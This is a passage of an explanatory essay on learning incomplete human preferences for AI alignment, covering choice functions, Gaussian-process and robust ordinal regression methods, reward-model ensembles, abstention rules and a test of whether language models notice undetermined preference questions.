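One defence of fitting a single utility function is that people have complete preferences but sometimes choose by mistake. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, discuss this defence and answer that the inconsistencies are too systematic for random error to explain. In one of their examples, a programme that cleans a polluted beach completely costs $750,000 a year, and a partial clean-up costs $250,000. When researchers asked people to choose between the two, 48% picked the complete clean-up. Other people instead filled in a missing figure to make the programmes equally attractive, and only 12% gave figures that implied a preference for the complete clean-up.

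People may still have had a ranking of the two programmes that one of the questions distorted. But in this example a learner would reach different conclusions from the two formats, and adding random error to its model would not show which format is more reliable.

People also make plenty of ordinary errors. Nielsen and Rigotti included a few questions in which one gamble paid more whatever the word was, and people stated a preference for that gamble only 89% of the time. Conflicting values don't explain why people would miss a gamble that always pays more. If people miss the better gamble in 11% of the easiest questions, many of the 14% who reversed a given preference may also have made a mistake.

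### How a shifting weight looks to the learner

Conflict can produce behaviour that looks like noise, so the two need not be rival explanations. Benavoli and colleagues prove a lemma about a person with two utility functions, such as one for income and one for free time. The person ranks options easily when the functions agree. When the functions disagree and the person has to choose anyway, the person combines them using whatever weight comes to mind, which differs slightly each time.

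Suppose that job x beats job y by i points of income and f points of free time, where either number can be negative. At weight w, the person chooses x if

w·i + (1 − w)·f > 0.

The weight comes from a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on the numbers from 0 to 1. It has mean t and a strength s, and a larger s keeps the draws closer to t. When s is large, the weight is approximately normal with standard deviation τ = √(t(1 − t)/s). The left-hand side of the inequality changes by i − f for each unit of w, so it is approximately normal too, with mean t·i + (1 − t)·f and standard deviation τ·|i − f|. The probability that it is positive gives the lemma:

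P(x chosen over y) ≈ Φ( (t·i + (1 − t)·f) / (τ·|i − f|) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

With t = 0.5 and s = 100, τ is 0.05, and about 95% of the weights fall between 0.4 and 0.6, the range in the job example. A+ offers half a point more income than A and the same free time. Compared with B, it offers 4.5 points more income and 4 points less free time. The average score gap is 0.25 in both comparisons, but the standard deviation of the gap is 0.025 against A and 0.425 against B.

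| First job | Second job | Average score gap | Standard deviation of the gap | How often the person chooses the first job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | A | 0.25 | 0.025 | Almost always |
| A+ | B | 0.25 | 0.425 | 72% |
| A | B | 0 | 0.4 | 50% |
| A+ | D | 0.375 | 0.21 | 96% |
| Job at (7.5, 6) | A | 1.25 | 0.175 | Almost always |

Anyone who models this person with one utility function will think they make mistakes, although they never do. Benavoli and colleagues describe such a person as fully rational but apparently "bounded-rational", meaning limited by something like haste or poor discrimination. The apparent noise is greatest when one job offers much more income and the other much more free time. A trade-off alone doesn't make the choices vary much, since the job at (7.5, 6) pays less than A and the person still chooses it almost every time. The person can also choose the same job nearly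 every time from a pair they don't rank. The order of A+ and D depends on which weight in the range we use, but the person chooses A+ 96% of the time.

The lemma implies that nobody passes up a gamble that pays more in every case, but the 89% figure shows that some people do. A realistic model would need to include ordinary mistakes as well as shifting weights.

The Bradley-Terry formula cannot represent noise that varies from pair to pair. Equal differences in reward must give equal probabilities, so no reward function can match the 72%, the near certainty and the even split between A and B all at once. Suppose the three pairs formed by A, A+ and B appear equally often in the learner's data. The best-fitting reward function predicts that the person will choose A+ over A 89% of the time and over B 83% of the time. It also ranks B above A and predicts that the person will choose B over A 61%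 of the time, although the recorded choices between them split evenly. B ranks higher because it beats A+ in 28% of their comparisons, while A almost never does.

Pooling data from many people makes the problem harder. If 72% of a crowd chose A+ over B, each person may have wavered, or 72% may have firmly preferred A+ and the rest B. *Identification of Incomplete Preferences* (Beresteanu and Rigotti, 2025) gives each option an upper and a lower utility for each person, and shows that such totals place bounds on how these utilities are distributed.

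### The averaging error

A better learner could use the correct formula in place of Bradley-Terry. Given enough choices, it would infer that the mean weight is 0.5. If it has to return one utility function, the natural candidate is the average one, which has that weight.

That function ties A and B at 5.5, so any raise puts A ahead. Raising A's income score to 8.01, for example, brings its total to 5.505. The person who has to choose would pick the improved A over B 50.5% of the time, but an agent that maximises the average function would pick it every time. By the small-improvement test, the learner has wrongly treated the two jobs as equally good rather than incomparable. More data of the same kind would not help, because each new choice makes the learner more confident that the weight is 0.5.

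A tie between A and B also wrongly implies that it doesn't matter which job the person gets. Depending on the weight, either job can be better by as much as 0.8, whereas A+ is never better than A by more than 0.3.

The mean weight may depend on how someone asks the question, as the answers about the beach did. If a new format made income more prominent and moved the mean from 0.45 to 0.55, the person would go from choosing A over B 16% of the time to choosing it 84% of the time. The learner would report a clear preference for B under the old format and for A under the new one. The person would choose A+ over A almost every time in either format.

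Economists who measure well-being face the same choice about weights. Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, observe that incomplete preferences give each person an interval of well-being instead of a number, so any procedure that produces a complete ranking involves a normative choice. Setting the weight at 0.5 is one such choice.

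Benavoli and colleagues conclude that current alignment methods are "flawed from the start" because they generally collect forced choices. Their lemma supports a narrower claim: forced choices mislead a learner that assumes the same noise for every pair, and fitting a single utility function misleads even a learner that models the noise correctly. The harm depends on how common gaps in people's preferences are.

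### When is one function good enough?

Gaps in people's preferences are uncommon in simple choices, according to the best available figures. Nielsen and Rigotti chose gambles that they expected people to have trouble comparing, but people still ranked about 97% of the pairs or called them equal. The researchers consider this good news for experimenters who use forced choices, which they think "approximate underlying tastes relatively well". Someone building a system to choose between two versions of a routine email could reasonably draw the same conclusion about forced choices.

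The figure may not carry over to harder choices. The gambles paid at most about $20, and everyone wanted more money, so people could be torn only about risk. A choice between careers involves goods that people find much harder to trade off. Even with gambles, the measured rate depends on the method. Nielsen and Rigotti cite experiments from the 1980s in which about 10% of people displayed indecision, and a 2015 study in which 87% said at some point that they were unsure, although that answer did not affect their pay. None of these experiments measured how often people have incomplete preferences on the questions where a mistaken ranking would matter most.

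Errors in a single function are also concentrated in pairs with large trade-offs, where gaps in a person's preferences cluster and the fit is consistently wrong. If 3% of comparisons were instead wrong at random, the remaining data would correct many of them. Because the errors are concentrated, a function can predict nearly every choice in a data set and still misdescribe most of the cases in which a person would have wanted to think for themselves.

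The other defence is that an agent has to do something. If it must accept a job on the person's behalf and the only offers are A+ and B, the average function selects A+, which is not a mistake because B is not better. The same holds for larger menus, since the average function is one of Aumann's and so always selects a maximal option. This is a good argument for using the average function when a single decision cannot wait.

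That argument is about how to act, but a value learner's output has other uses. The person may ask which job is better, or another system may use the answer to decide whether to consult the person. A learner that keeps the range of weights can accept A+ when it has to and still report that B was a reasonable choice, while one that has kept only the average will report that A+ was better.

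## How can a learner produce a partial ranking?

Fitting one utility function to forced choices produces a complete ranking, so a designer who wants a partial one has to change either the question or how the learner uses the answers. The most direct change is to let people select more than one option.

### Selecting several options

Suppose we show someone a menu and ask them to cross out every option that is worse than something else on it. They may leave one option or several. Economists use the term "choice function" for the rule that maps each menu to the options that remain.

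Given all four jobs, the person from the earlier example would reject A, because A+ is better, and keep A+, B and D. Given only A and B, they would keep both. *Learning Choice Functions via Pareto-Embeddings* (Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier, 2020) explains why a single score handles such selections badly. If the learner selects the top k options, the number selected is fixed in advance. If it selects every option that scores above a threshold, it ignores what else is available, so a threshold that excludes A from the four jobs also excludes A when the only other job is B.

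Their solution scores each option on several utilities. One option dominates another if it scores at least as high on every utility and higher on at least one. The predicted selection is every option that no other option on the menu dominates. If the two utilities are the job scores at w = 0.4 and w = 0.6, this rule produces exactly the selections above.

Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier train a neural network to compute these scores from an option's features. The training loss penalises a selected option's scores if another option dominates it or comes close to doing so. For each rejected option, the loss takes the option that comes closest to dominating it and penalises any shortfall. When both penalties are zero, the scores reproduce every selection in the data. Two further terms give similar options similar scores and keep the scores near zero.

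They tested the network on 14 artificial problems, most with 40,960 menus of ten options. Its score is the average of the share of selected options it correctly selects and the share of rejected options it correctly rejects, so random guessing gets 50%. The network beat guessing on every problem and passed 90% on five. It always used two utilities, although some problems had five objectives.

### The probability of a selection

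People make mistakes, so a learner also needs a formula for how likely each selection is. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2023), in *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes*, supply one. Let u₁, …, u_d be the person's utilities and σ the amount of noise, and define

b(x, y) = Φ((u₁(x) − u₁(y)) / σ) × … × Φ((u_d(x) − u_d(y)) / σ),

where Φ is again the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This is the probability that x appears to beat y on every utility. If the person leaves the set C from a menu, the likelihood of that selection is the product of

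- 1 − b(x, y) − b(y, x), for every pair x and y in C, and
- 1 − ∏ (1 − b(x, v)), for every rejected option v, where the product runs over the options x in C.

The first factor is the probability that neither of two selected options beats the other outright. The second is the probability that at least one selected option beats the rejected one, though the person never has to say which one does.

For the jobs, with the scores at w = 0.4 and w = 0.6 as utilities and σ = 0.2, the formula gives:

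| Menu | Selects only the first | Selects only the second | Selects both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ and A | 79% | 1% | 20% |
| A and B | Almost never | Almost never | Almost always |
| A+ and D | 40% | Almost never | 60% |

This person selects both A+ and A a fifth of the time, even though they rank A+ higher, so one joint selection is weak evidence of a gap.

The formula can't represent ties properly. Two options with equal scores on both utilities have only a 50% chance of joint selection, so if someone always selects both, the fitted scores will move apart in opposite directions on the two utilities. The learner then treats a tie as a gap, though perhaps a narrow one that a modest improvement would close. Gerasimou's gift-card experiment had the opposite weakness, since it counted joint selections as ties. A learner needs some menus with slightly improved options to distinguish ties from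 gaps.

To find the utilities, Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga use Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. Before seeing any data, the learner assumes only that options with similar features tend to have similar utilities. It then updates on the selections to produce a best estimate of each utility and a band of uncertainty around it.

Benavoli and colleagues' 2025 paper on AI safety gives an example with two utilities, in which each option is a number from 1 to 9. Option 6.8 has utilities of 9.47 and 3.05, both higher than option 2.8's 7.25 and 1.79, so a person choosing between them selects only 6.8. Option 5.2 has utilities of 9.1 and 8.88. Its first utility is slightly lower than 6.8's and its second is much higher, so the person keeps both options. From 100 choices among 60 options, the learner recovered the shape of both hidden utility curves.

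In that example the person selects an option only if it comes first on at least one utility. With two options and no ties, this is the same as selecting the undominated ones, but the two rules can differ on larger menus. Among the four jobs, B comes first at w = 0.4 and A+ at w = 0.6, so a person using the 2025 rule would cross out D. A learner that assumed the 2020 rule would then wrongly conclude that some other job beats D, an error that menus of two would avoid.

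### How well does it work, and at what cost?

The 2023 experiments used five engineering data sets. In one, the options were settings for a 3D printer, and the three utilities were the roughness, strength and stretch of the printed part. The program compared options in pairs, selecting one if it was better on all three utilities and both otherwise. The choice-function learner predicted 88% to 93% of held-out selections correctly. Three ordinary preference learners can't accept joint selections, so the researchers settled those pairs by coin flip, and these learners were 73% to 84% accurate. They were much more accurate when the researchers instead picked the option that was better on most of the three properties. On one data set, the best of them reached 93%, compared with 91% for the choice-function learner.

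The test favoured the new method because the choices followed that method's rule exactly. It shows that the method can find several utilities when they exist, and that forcing answers destroys information about them, but it is not evidence that people choose this way.

The modeller also has to choose how many utilities to fit. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga add utilities one at a time until the model gets no better at predicting choices left out of the fit. This procedure found the correct number, three, on all five data sets. On the printer data the predictive score, for which higher is better, was −16,335 with one utility, −186 with two, −152 with three and −160 with four. The score for one utility means little, because 1 − b(x, y) − b(y, x) is then always zero, so the model rules out joint selections before seeing any data. The useful comparison is between two and three utilities, and on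 another data set those scores were close, at −138 with two and −136 with three.

Learning several utilities takes more computation than learning a single reward. With d utilities and t different options, the learner has to store and invert d tables of t × t numbers, although approximations exist for large t. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026) warn in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* that the computation can grow factorially with the size of the menu. Large menus are also less informative about each rejected option, because more of the selected options could be the one that beats it.

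The tutorial doesn't cover reinforcement learning from human feedback, but it notes that the modelling techniques are similar and that other kinds of model can use the same likelihoods. An engineer could therefore give a reward model two outputs in its last layer instead of one, let annotators keep both answers, and fit the result with the formula above. The fitting will probably cause some trouble, because in the 2023 comparison the neural network from 2020 often failed to find utilities that matched even its training data, and the Gaussian processes clearly outperformed it.

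### Keeping every function that fits

Robust ordinal regression, which Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński introduced in 2008, works with ordinary comparisons. It comes from decision support, where an analyst helps someone choose among options judged on several criteria. The person compares a few options they know well, and the learner keeps every utility function that reproduces all the answers. *Robust Ordinal Regression in case of Imprecise Evaluations* (2012) calls these functions "compatible". Option x is necessarily preferred to y if x is at least as good as y under every compatible function, and possibly preferred if this holds under at least one.

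Suppose the learner starts with no idea how someone weighs income against free time, so w can be anything from 0 to 1. The person says that a job at (7, 5) is better than job B, at (4, 7). The first job offers 3 more points of income and 2 fewer of free time, so every compatible weight satisfies

3w − 2(1 − w) ≥ 0, which means w ≥ 0.4.

The person then says that a job at (6, 6) is better than job A, at (8, 3). This gives −2w + 3(1 − w) ≥ 0, so w ≤ 0.6. Together, the two answers give the range used throughout the job example.

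The answers also settle the order of some pairs that nobody asked about. The job at (7.5, 6) beats B when w is above about 0.22 and beats A when w is below about 0.86. It became necessarily preferred to B after the first answer and to A after the second. Each of A and B is still possibly preferred to the other, because their order changes at w = 0.5.

To check any pair of options x and y, a computer finds the compatible function u that is least favourable to x by minimising u(x) − u(y), with each of the person's answers as a linear constraint. If the minimum is zero or more, x is necessarily preferred to y. *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) solves such linear programs for every pair of options. Each program is quick to solve, but a thousand options require nearly a million of them, one for each ordered pair.

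The functions can be more general than weighted sums of the raw scores. *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps* (2015) allows any increasing function of each criterion and adds the results. *Supporting the robust ordinal regression approach to multiple criteria decision aiding* (Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco, 2021) applies such a model to ten Asian and Pacific countries, using the Economist Intelligence Unit's scores for five aspects of democracy. An imagined analyst ranks Malaysia above Mongolia, Singapore above Timor-Leste, and the Philippines above Papua New Guinea. Together with the scores, these three judgments rank 22 of the 45 pairs of countries and leave the other 23 unranked. For example, Taiwan ranks above Papua New Guinea despite a lower score for political culture, because Taiwan scores higher than the Philippines on every criterion and the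 analyst ranked the Philippines above Papua New Guinea.

How many pairs stay open depends partly on the model. Compared with A, a job at (7, 4.5) gives up one point of income and gains one and a half points of free time. This is half of the trade the person accepted when they preferred the job at (6, 6). With a weighted sum, the new job must be at least as good as A. If any increasing functions are allowed, half of an acceptable trade might be unacceptable, so the pair stays open. *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions* (2023) shows in a related setting that a more restrictive model makes all the predictions of a looser one and possibly more, as long as both can fit the answers. The paper treats this as an advantage of the restrictive model, but someone looking for gaps in a person's ranking can rely on the extra predictions only if the restriction fits that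 person's preferences.

Forced choices also cause problems. If the person has to choose between A and B and happens to click on B, the range shrinks to 0.4–0.5, and the learner reports that B is necessarily preferred to both A and D. If the person later clicks on A, only w = 0.5 remains, which leaves the average function instead of a partial ranking. If they had instead chosen A over B and B over A+, no weight would fit. The basic method doesn't allow for noise, so the questionnaire has to let people skip a pair.

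### Reward models that must agree

Wang proposes an ensemble of reward models that weigh the same objectives slightly differently. Wang requires the models to be unanimous, whereas engineers usually combine an ensemble by voting or averaging. If every model scores option x above option y, the system prefers x, and if every model scores the two equally, it is indifferent. If the models disagree, it reports a hard choice.

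Two ensemble members, one at w = 0.4 and one at w = 0.6, are enough for the job example. They agree that A+ beats A but disagree about whether A or B is better. A small raise for A doesn't end the disagreement, so the system passes the small-improvement test. With more objectives, an ensemble needs a member for each corner of the region of acceptable weights, and each member adds to the cost of training and running the system. Wang expects an ensemble to be slower and more expensive than a single model, and doesn't test whether it is practical.

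The proposal specifies how to use a set of reward models but says little about how to learn that set. An engineer might train the same model several times on the same forced choices, from different random starting points. The resulting models would disagree where data are scarce, but with more data they would all approach the same best-fitting function. Their disagreement about A and B would fade even if the person's values had not changed. The engineer therefore needs another source for the models, such as the extreme weights that robust ordinal regression does not rule out, or the separate utilities of a choice-function learner.

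### Do weighted sums and Pareto fronts miss the gaps?

Wang introduced the ensemble because current AI agents cannot tell a hard choice from a tie or a clear preference, which the paper calls the Identification Problem. Wang argues that both of the usual ways of pursuing several objectives have this problem. A weighted sum gives every option one number and so ranks every pair. The alternative is to list the Pareto front, the options that no other option dominates on the original objectives. But two options can both be on the front when one is clearly better, as in Wang's example of preventing the Holocaust or having a piece of cake, or when they are equally good, like different bundles of apples and oranges on one indifference curve.

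The point about weighted sums applies to any single sum, but not to a collection of them such as Wang's own ensemble.

The point about Pareto fronts holds when the axes are the raw objectives. Measured by income and free time, neither A nor the job at (7.5, 6) dominates the other, so both can be on the front, although the person prefers the second at every weight they accept. If the axes are instead the scores at w = 0.4 and w = 0.6, the second job, at (6.6, 6.9), dominates A, at (5.0, 6.0). A and B, which is at (5.8, 5.2), still don't dominate each other. Two equally good jobs would have identical scores on both axes. Pareto comparisons on these axes therefore distinguish preferences, ties and gaps correctly.

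Wang goes too far in saying that no later step in the optimisation process can make the distinction. Unanimity among reward models is Pareto dominance with the reward models as the objectives, so the ensemble is itself a form of the method Wang criticises. A narrower but important claim still holds: a list of objectives contains no information about which trade-offs a person accepts, so that information has to come from people. A designer who writes down "safety" and "comfort" and computes the Pareto front has not found any gaps in anyone's preferences.

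Wang doubts that people can report which options they find incommensurable. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona may prefer it, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have found the choice hard and then formed a preference, and the pick looks the same in each case. Adding "incommensurable" to the list of answers would require respondents to distinguish it from uncertainty and indifference, which Wang thinks takes expert training. That seems too pessimistic about indifference. When Nielsen and Rigotti's participants, who were not experts, compared a gamble with itself, they called it a tie and almost never said they didn't know. People also don't need to understand the word "incommensurable" to train a choice-function learner, since they only choose which options to cross out. Uncertainty is harder to separate, because a person who is unsure which of two jobs they prefer will cross out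 neither, just as they would if they found the jobs incommensurable.

### What the choices leave open

Even honest choices do not determine the utilities uniquely. Benavoli and colleagues note in the 2025 paper that choices determine a utility only up to an increasing transformation, which keeps the order of the scores but can change the distances between them. The labels are also arbitrary, since swapping the first and second utilities leaves the choices the same.

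Those distances don't affect choices between jobs, but they can affect choices that involve gambles, such as the coin flip between A and B. A learner that will have to act under risk therefore needs some gambles on its menus.

Different sets of functions can also give the same answer for every pair. For their ten countries, Arcidiacono and colleagues first found four functions that reproduced the partial ranking, then showed that three were enough, and then found a different three that separated the countries more sharply. They suggest using the functions as explanations. For instance, if the analyst asks how Malaysia could rank above Singapore, the whole difference in one of the final three functions comes from political participation, where Malaysia scores 4.44 and Singapore 2.78. This is a possible reason for the ranking, but it need not be the analyst's own.

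The choice of options also limits what a learner can find out. With the four jobs, any range of weights that starts below 0.41 and ends above 0.53 produces the same selections from every menu. The learner could not tell the person in our example from someone who accepts every weight from 0 to 1 and so won't trade any amount of money against any amount of time. Comparing B with the job at (7, 5) would distinguish them, because only the person in our example ranks that pair.

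Fitting too few utility functions is worse than fitting too many. Representing the person's preferences over the six jobs with different perks takes three, so a learner with only two must either rank a pair that the person leaves open or leave open a pair that the person ranks. In one of the 2023 simulations, accuracy rose until the learner had three utility functions, the correct number, and then stayed level up to five.

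A person with one utility function can also look as though they have several. Benavoli and colleagues describe someone who cannot tell options apart when their utilities are too close. Suppose this person's weight is exactly 0.5 and they cannot detect differences smaller than 0.3. Like our person, they reject neither A+ nor B. But they also reject neither A+ nor A, which differ by the same 0.25. A learner can therefore distinguish poor discrimination from a real conflict by using pairs in which one option is slightly better in some respect and worse in none.

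### A range kept out of ignorance

Robust ordinal regression produced a range of weights from 0.4 to 0.6 after two answers. That range reflects the learner's remaining uncertainty and may differ from the range of weights that the person's values permit.

The country example shows how different the two can be. One of the first four functions that Arcidiacono and colleagues found gives Taiwan 0.9995 out of 1 for its electoral score of 9.58, and gives Japan 0.0003 for its score of 9.17. Hardly anyone believes that this small difference outweighs everything else about a democracy. The function is in the set only because the analyst's three answers didn't exclude it, so it would be a mistake to tell the analyst that their values permit such a view.

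Wang makes the same distinction between the ensemble and robust optimisation, which looks for options that do well whichever weight in a range turns out to be correct. Wang adds that robust optimisation uses a continuous range of weights and the ensemble uses separate ones, but this difference matters less because the two end weights alone give the same ranking of jobs as the whole range.

A learner can represent both things at once by treating the person's range, from l to h, as the unknown. When the person says that the job at (7, 5) is better than B, this must hold for every weight in their range, so l is at least 0.4. Similarly, if they prefer the job at (6, 6) to A, h is at most 0.6. If they then say that they cannot rank A and B, their answer, taken at face value, shows that the range extends to both sides of 0.5. Robust ordinal regression would treat that answer as a skipped question,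 which gives it no information. If they cannot rank A+ and B either, l must also be below 0.47.

The learner has now narrowed l to between 0.4 and 0.47 and h to between 0.5 and 0.6. It can report that the person prefers the job at (7.5, 6) to A and cannot rank A and B. The order of B and D changes at w = 0.53, so the learner cannot yet determine whether the person prefers B or cannot rank the two. Ordinary robust ordinal regression would describe A and B in the same way as B and D, but distinguishing the two cases helps the learner work out what to ask next.

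Benavoli and colleagues defend this two-level approach against the objection that an AI system should use imprecise probabilities because it knows so little about people. They reply that how a system learns is separate from the preferences it learns about, so it can hold precise probabilities about a person whose preferences are incomplete. In the Gaussian process model, the bands of uncertainty around each utility represent the learner's ignorance and narrow as the data grow, but the conflict between the utilities remains.

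The person may also lack information, and more choices of the same kind will not reveal that. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga mention a laptop buyer who doesn't know whether they will use it for simulations or office work. They model this buyer with several utilities, exactly as they would model a buyer torn between speed and weight. More information would fill the gap in the first buyer's preferences, as it would for the start-up job, but not in the second buyer's.

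## When should a learner report that two options are unranked?

A report that jobs A and B are unranked is a claim about the person's preferences. It can be wrong if the learner has too little data, the jobs are exactly equal, or the person lacks facts about them. The learner can test for each of these before making the report.

### Would more evidence settle the comparison?

More data narrows a range of weights that comes from the learner's ignorance, but it doesn't close a real gap in the person's preferences. In the job example, the order of five pairs depends on the weight on income. The order changes at 0.41 for A+ and D, at 0.47 for both A+ and B and A and D, at 0.5 for A and B, and at 0.53 for B and D. Someone whose weight is exactly 0.45 can rank all five pairs with enough thought, and their answers place the weight between 0.41 and 0.47.

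The person in our example declines to rank any of the five. Two earlier answers had already placed the person's range of weights between 0.4 and 0.6. If the learner takes each refusal to mean that the person has no ranking, the range must start between 0.4 and 0.41 and end between 0.53 and 0.6. That locates the lower end to within 0.01 but brings the learner no closer to a single weight.

Noise makes this test slow when people have to choose every time. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, calculates that detecting a preference takes about 2.63/δ² choices, where δ is the chance of choosing the favoured option minus one half. This allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real preference. Someone with a weight of 0.45 favours B over A by 0.4 points, so under the Bradley-Terry formula they choose B about 60% of the time. The learner would need about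 270 choices to detect this, so a fairly even split after thirty is weak evidence of a gap or a tie.

Asking one person about A and B 270 times would not work either, because people remember their answers. Lee's formula for correlated judgments implies that if each answer has a correlation of 0.01 with every other, even an unlimited number of answers carries no more information than 100 independent ones. Asking about different pairs, as above, is a better use of the person's time.

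### Does a small improvement settle it?

The learner should improve each job in turn. If it improves only job A and A+ does not beat B, B may already have been better than A. Let B+ be job B with half a point more free time (4, 7.5).

| The person's view of A and B | A+ or B? | A or B+? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (weight 0.5) | A+ | B+ |
| B slightly better (weight 0.45) | B | B+ |
| A slightly better (weight 0.55) | A+ | A |
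| Unranked (weights 0.4 to 0.6) | Declines | Declines |

Anyone with a single weight prefers at least one of the improved jobs to its rival, even if they had not noticed which of the original jobs they preferred. Only someone with a gap in their preferences should decline to rank the jobs both times.

However, people who cannot detect small differences may also decline both times. They would also decline to rank A+ against A, which suggests that the improvement was too small, and the learner can then try a larger one. Raising A's income score to 9 puts A half a point ahead of B at a weight of 0.5, twice the lead that A+ had. The person with a gap would keep declining until A's income score reached 10 or B's free-time score reached 9.

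With forced choices, the learner has to compare how often the person chooses each option instead. The person with shifting weights chooses A+ over A almost always, but over B only 72% of the time. Mistakes make this difference harder to detect, since Nielsen and Rigotti's participants failed 11% of the time to choose a gamble that always paid more. Distinguishing a 28% rate of choosing B from an 11% rate of mistakes takes roughly fifty choices by Lee's standard.

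### Does the informed person still decline?

A person who lacks information can produce the same pattern of refusals. For example, the person who could not rank the start-up job against the secure one might still be unable to after a small raise at either company. The learner can ask which job they would take if they knew the start-up would survive, and which if they knew it would fail. If they can answer both questions, they could not rank the jobs because they did not know whether the start-up would survive.

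For jobs A and B, the learner should describe the pay and hours, answer any other questions, and ask again another day. If the person can't think of anything they could learn about the jobs that would change their answer, a gap in their preferences becomes the most likely explanation.

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) identifies a less obvious kind of missing information. Some priorities apply to a whole set of decisions and can't settle one decision alone. For example, someone may want A if their partner takes a job with plenty of free time, and B if their partner takes a well-paid one. If asked only about A and B, they would decline to rank them, even if one were slightly improved. But they have a definite ranking of the couple's joint plans, so the learner has to specify which job the partner will take when it asks about A and B.

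People also decline for reasons unrelated to the options. Flanigan and Si warn that some people may overuse such an answer to avoid the effort of deciding. The learner can check for this by including easy pairs, because a person who declines to rank A+ and A probably isn't torn between income and free time. In moral cases, people may also want someone else to take responsibility, as McElfresh, Chan and colleagues note in *Indecision Modeling* (2020). Someone might refuse to choose which of two patients gets a kidney while thinking one has the stronger claim. Asking "which is better?" separately from "which would you choose?" can reveal that judgement.

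### What does a wrong report cost?

These tests never make a gap certain, so the learner has to compare the cost of being wrong with the cost of another question. Let F be the cost of stating a false ranking, R the cost of reporting a gap that does not exist, and Q the cost of a question that would settle the matter. If p is the learner's probability for the likeliest ranking, and g is its probability that the pair is unranked, the expected costs are:

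- (1 − p) × F for stating the ranking
- (1 − g) × R for reporting a gap
- Q for asking the person

With F = 10, R = 4 and Q = 1, the learner should state a ranking if p is above 0.9, report a gap if g is above 0.75, and otherwise ask. Suppose that after trying small improvements, it assigns a 60% probability to a gap between A and B, 30% to B being better and 10% to A being better. The expected loss is 7 for stating that B is better, 1.6 for reporting a gap and 1 for asking, so the learner should ask. If the informed person still declines and g rises to 0.9, the expected loss from reporting a gap falls to 0.4.

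If the question had only an even chance of settling the matter, the learner would lose 1 by asking and, half the time, another 1.6 by reporting the gap anyway. The expected loss would be 1.8, compared with 1.6 for reporting immediately, so the learner should report the gap without asking.

The case for reporting that options are unranked also depends on the decision. Wang points out that a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to the driver would defeat its own purpose and could be dangerous. Wang therefore recommends paying most attention to hard choices where an agent does not have to choose often or quickly. Choosing a career is clearly one of these. A false ranking also does more harm if the jobs are unranked than if they are equal. Either of two equal jobs would do, but someone who is told that A is better when the jobs are unranked may give up a decision they had good reason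 to make themselves.

### Why isn't low confidence enough?

The condition for stating a ranking is a version of the standard rule for machine-learning systems that can abstain. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces this approach to C. K. Chow's 1957 work. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of c, the system should answer only when its probability of being right is above 1 − c. For two possible answers, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) expresses this as abstaining whenever the probability of either answer is between c and 1 − c. If c is 0.2, the system abstains when that probability is between 20% and 80%.

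A learner that applies this rule to forced choices will abstain on jobs A and B, because the person chooses each half the time. But it would also abstain if the jobs were exactly equally good or if it had no data. Wang makes the same objection to identifying hard choices by entropy, a measure of how evenly a system spreads probability over the options.

The rule can also miss unranked pairs. The person with shifting weights chooses A+ over D 96% of the time, so the learner would confidently report that A+ is better, even though the person does not rank the two.

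*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes abstaining because a case is novel from abstaining because it is ambiguous. A case is novel when the system has seen little or nothing like it, and ambiguous when similar cases have had different answers. This distinction helps in judging whether more evidence would settle a comparison, since more data reduces novelty. But ambiguity can come from ties and careless answers as well as from gaps in a person's preferences.

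Some ranking methods don't distinguish between pairs whose order is unknown and pairs that are unranked. In *Label Ranking with Abstention* (Cheng and Hüllermeier, 2011), a learner that is not sure enough of the order of two options declares them "incomparable". *Bounded-Abstention Pairwise Learning to Rank* (2025) lets the designer set the minimum share of pairs that the learner must rank. If the designer chose half, the learner would have to rank at least three of the six pairs of jobs. At least two of those rankings would be false, because the person ranks only one pair, A+ and A.

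A better approach is to make "unranked" one of the learner's answers, alongside "A is better", "B is better" and "equal". The learner can then report that a pair is unranked when it is, for example, 95% sure of that. If none of the four answers is probable enough, it should abstain, which means only that it doesn't know the answer.

### Can language models tell when a comparison is open?

Many assistants would learn what people want by reading what they have written. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested whether language models notice when someone's stated preferences do not settle a question. They gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS 120B usually thirty prompts for each type of question. The answers to "determined" questions followed from the stated preferences, while the correct response to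 "undetermined" questions was that nobody could tell.

One test gave four models a person's ranked list of fifty items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer. If one bundle contains the first and fourth items and the other contains the second and third, the ranking doesn't determine which one the person prefers. When one bundle was better item by item, all four models answered correctly every time. When neither was, GPT-5.2 recognised 17% of the time that the ranking didn't determine the answer, and the other three never did.

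The models almost always chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item instead, which is a lexicographic rule like the safety-first ranking of jobs. They used this rule in 83% to 100% of these answers. When they compared one high-ranked item with a bundle of lower-ranked ones, they always chose the single item, even when the bundle had about twenty items. A learner that treated income this way would choose A over B however much free time B offered.

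An assumption does less harm if the user can see it. Hosseini and colleagues found that no model stated the rule as an assumption in more than 17% of its answers. Letting the models write and run code did not help with these questions, because they built the same assumption into their programs.

In another test, the models read 150 comparisons among 100 items and had to determine whether the person preferred one item to another. The answer is determined if a chain of comparisons, such as "a over b" and "b over c", connects the two items. Otherwise, the question is open. The table shows how often each model was right. The determined questions used chains of nine. In the multiple-choice version, one option was that there was not enough information to decide.

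| Model | Chain, free answer | Chain, multiple choice | No chain, free answer | No chain, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 33% | 0% | 100% |
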